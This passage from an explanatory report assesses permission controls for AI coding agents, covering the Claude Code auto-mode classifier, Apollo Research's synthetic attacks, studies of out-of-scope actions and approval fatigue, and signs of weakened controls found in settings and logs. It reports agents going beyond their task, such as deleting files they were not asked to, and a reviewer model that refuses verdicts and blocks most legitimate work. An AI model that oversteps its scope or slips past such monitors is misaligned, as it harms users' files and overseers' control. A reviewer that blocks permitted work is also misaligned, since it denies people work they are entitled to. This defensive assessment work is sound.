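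The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, which probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The choice of commands also favoured the classifier. It mainly compares an action with what the user asked for, so a clearly dangerous command in an ordinary coding task should stand out.

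Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Harder tests of the classifier

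Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic's changes helped with more than the examples it had received.

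Ambiguous requests are much harder. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk weren't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

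In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. Claude Code's figure comes from only 24 actions.

| What Claude Code's classifier had to catch | Missed |
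|---|---|
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people | 11% |
| Real cases of overstepping at Anthropic | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, later study | 54% |
| Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests, earlier study | 81% |

The classifier does worst where the user hasn't said what is allowed. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without telling it to delete only the user's own. A classifier can't fairly be blamed for not enforcing a rule nobody gave it, but in real use the files would still be deleted.

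When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the miss rate on those 132 actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The three agents also reran all the tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the scope therefore seems to be an easy and effective precaution. Auto mode may make this precaution less effective, because Anthropic uses it to encourage Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

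With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused to give a verdict every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of legitimate actions blocked also rose, from 23 to 134 of 224. Refusals could therefore lead people to weaken other controls for a reason unrelated to trust, since people have a strong reason to turn off a reviewer that blocks 60% of legitimate work.

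### Whether a classifier reduces over-reliance

The best argument for auto mode is that many people provided little protection before it. If a quarter of sessions already skip permission checks, moving those users to auto mode adds a layer of protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe, because each decision uses up some of that person's attention.

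The tester study allows a rough calculation. Suppose a session produces 100 prompts, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the average is 11%. If a filter instead passes on only the 20 riskiest prompts and approves the rest, the reviewer still catches 17% of the dangerous commands they see. The shorter list is therefore safer if it includes more than about 65% of the dangerous commands (0.11 ÷ 0.17). Both arrangements miss most dangerous commands, and the filter would help much more if it blocked them itself.

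The opposing argument is that a convenient classifier makes a sandbox look like unnecessary work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring, and presents auto mode as needing little upkeep. An organisation that keeps running into its sandbox's limits could easily conclude that the classifier is enough.

Three customer stories in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) show auto mode replacing some other controls, but not sandboxes. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stopped relying on hand-written lists of approved commands when it moved to auto mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, kept rules that block the most dangerous commands. The software company Gusto kept a proxy that restricts its agents' tools, and one of its engineers still checks each action by hand when working on production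 systems. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so a customer that had removed its sandbox and regretted it would be unlikely to appear.

Some companies also write security rules as instructions in a project file that Claude reads. Often no hard limit was available, so these instructions don't always mean that a company has replaced a hard limit with a learned one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such instructions with Claude Code's built-in controls. The controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions by an automated count, and human reviewers' labels suggest that the true share is lower. No permission rule can enforce an instruction such as "never commit secrets", because the rules don't inspect file contents.

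OpenAI and Anthropic switched off learned safeguards in their own tests because they trusted the containment. This is the clearest documented case of one control replacing another, and it is the reverse of refusals leading people to weaken other controls.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a normal setup step. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

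Anthropic's recommendations are closer to Willison's view than its marketing might suggest. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised using the feature in isolated environments, and Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems. The advice to review actions does not necessarily conflict with the 13.6% result, because reading a few important commands carefully is a different task from clicking through dozens of routine ones.

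A sandbox can also reduce fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands that stay within the boundary don't need approval. An organisation that wants fewer prompts can therefore use both a classifier and a sandbox. The tester study compared the classifier only with people, so it doesn't support removing the sandbox.

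### Complacency and risk compensation

In a 1993 study of over-reliance on automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people monitoring an automated system during a flight simulation missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This happened only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. A busy developer might likewise miss the failures of a model that behaves well in session after session, though nobody has shown that the finding carries over.

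Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks a reliable system as often as is worthwhile will still miss some failures. By that standard, an assessor has to work out how much checking the risk justifies before calling a developer complacent.

Risk compensation is the related idea that people who feel safer take more risks. Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules hadn't reduced road deaths because drivers responded by driving less carefully. Later work has disputed the size of this effect. For example, Cohen and Einav found in 2003 that compulsory seat-belt laws saved lives, and found no clear sign of the riskier driving that Peltzman's theory predicts. People may therefore compensate for a safeguard a little without cancelling its benefit.

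An assessor can estimate how much loosening it would take to cancel the benefit of refusals. In the earlier worked example, each deployment faced 10,000 theft attempts. A working egress filter let through 200 of them, and the filter was completely open in 1% of deployments, for an average of 298 thefts without refusals. Suppose refusals make people careless about the filter, so that it is open in a share q of deployments. Refusals stop being worthwhile when

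(1 − q) × thefts with a working filter + q × thefts with an open filter = 298

where both theft counts include the effect of refusals.

| How refusals perform | Thefts, filter working | Thefts, filter open | Share of open filters that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 5%, independently of the filter | 10 | 500 | 59% |
| Miss 5%, including everything the filter misses | 200 | 500 | 33% |
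| Miss 96%, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise | 192 | 9,600 | 1.1% |

Refusals that work well against a threat would do net harm only if people became extremely careless with other controls. If refusals barely work, almost any loosening does net harm, because the share of open filters has to rise only from 1% to 1.1% to cancel their benefit. Over-reliance would therefore be most dangerous when someone sees a model refuse openly harmful requests and then relaxes a control that protects against phishing.

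Even a smaller loosening of the filter matters. If the filter is open in 10% of deployments instead of 1%, refusals that miss 5% independently leave an average of 59 thefts instead of 15. Refusals would still be worth having, but an assessor who ignored the loosening would underestimate thefts by a factor of about four.

### What an experiment would need

None of these studies varied how often a model refuses and then measured how people set their other controls, and such an experiment may not exist. One of the closest, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), varied who makes the permission decisions. In a simulated day, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent that took 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its task. Some people allowed or denied each action themselves. Others had a model that allowed some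 actions and asked them about the rest, and others wrote their own standing rules to allow, ask about or never allow four kinds of action.

| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model asked about some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Person wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fatigue would predict the opposite, since the people with the fewest prompts should have been the most careful. The people who wrote rules may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, a form of risk compensation. This is a guess, because Yan didn't test it. These people also saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", and Yan added some people to the group later without random assignment. Eighteen actions may also be too few to tire anyone.

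An experiment on refusals would need to assign developers at random to versions of one agent that refuse harmful steps at different rates but are equally good at ordinary work. If the version that refused more were also more capable, developers might loosen controls around it for that reason instead. They would need several weeks with the agent to form habits, and they would have to be free to change the sandbox, the list of permitted sites and the permission rules. They would also have to see the refusals, since refusals they didn't notice couldn't affect how they set those controls.

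The experiment should also vary the number of approval prompts to separate trust from fatigue. If prompts are rare and people still loosen controls around the version that refuses more, fatigue can't be the explanation. The researchers should use fake credentials and a sealed network so that loosening a control does no real harm.

If 25% of developers turn off a control with one version and 35% with the other, the experiment would need about 330 people per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model developer such as Anthropic could more cheaply compare people's settings before and after a model upgrade, with users who stayed on the old model as a control group. That comparison couldn't separate the effect of better refusals from that of better coding, but it would show whether people loosen controls when the model improves.

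### Warning signs in settings and logs

Even without such an experiment, an assessor can check whether people in a particular organisation are weakening controls. It also matters why they are doing so, because the organisation can fix prompt fatigue by cutting prompts, but misplaced trust in refusals calls for restoring the control.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions start in bypass mode | Default mode in settings files, launch commands | Fatigue or convenience |
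| An allow rule covers all shell commands or an interpreter | Settings files | Fatigue or convenience |
| Approvals get faster and more frequent as a session goes on | Logs of prompts and responses | Fatigue |
| A sandbox, deny rule or network limit disappears soon after a model upgrade or a move to auto mode | Version history of settings | Trust or replacement |
| A written instruction covers something that a deny rule could block | Project instruction files | Replacement |
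| A request to remove a control cites the model's refusal rate | Change records, risk assessments | Trust or replacement |

The assessor has to read the settings files to find the broad allow rules, because watching a session in auto mode won't reveal them. Auto mode ignores these rules without deleting them, so they take effect again as soon as someone switches to manual mode.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since people also approve out of habit or because a deadline is close. An organisation can test this using Anthropic's method of occasionally replacing the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous command that never runs. If staff approve most of these, manual review adds little protection.

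Administrators can also set the most important limits so that tired users can't click past them. Deny rules block in every mode, including bypass mode, and Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode for a whole organisation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) raises the concern that "always allow" choices widen what the agent can do without anyone noticing. An assessor should therefore look for the date and owner of each standing permission, and ask for its removal if nobody can explain why the agent still needs it.
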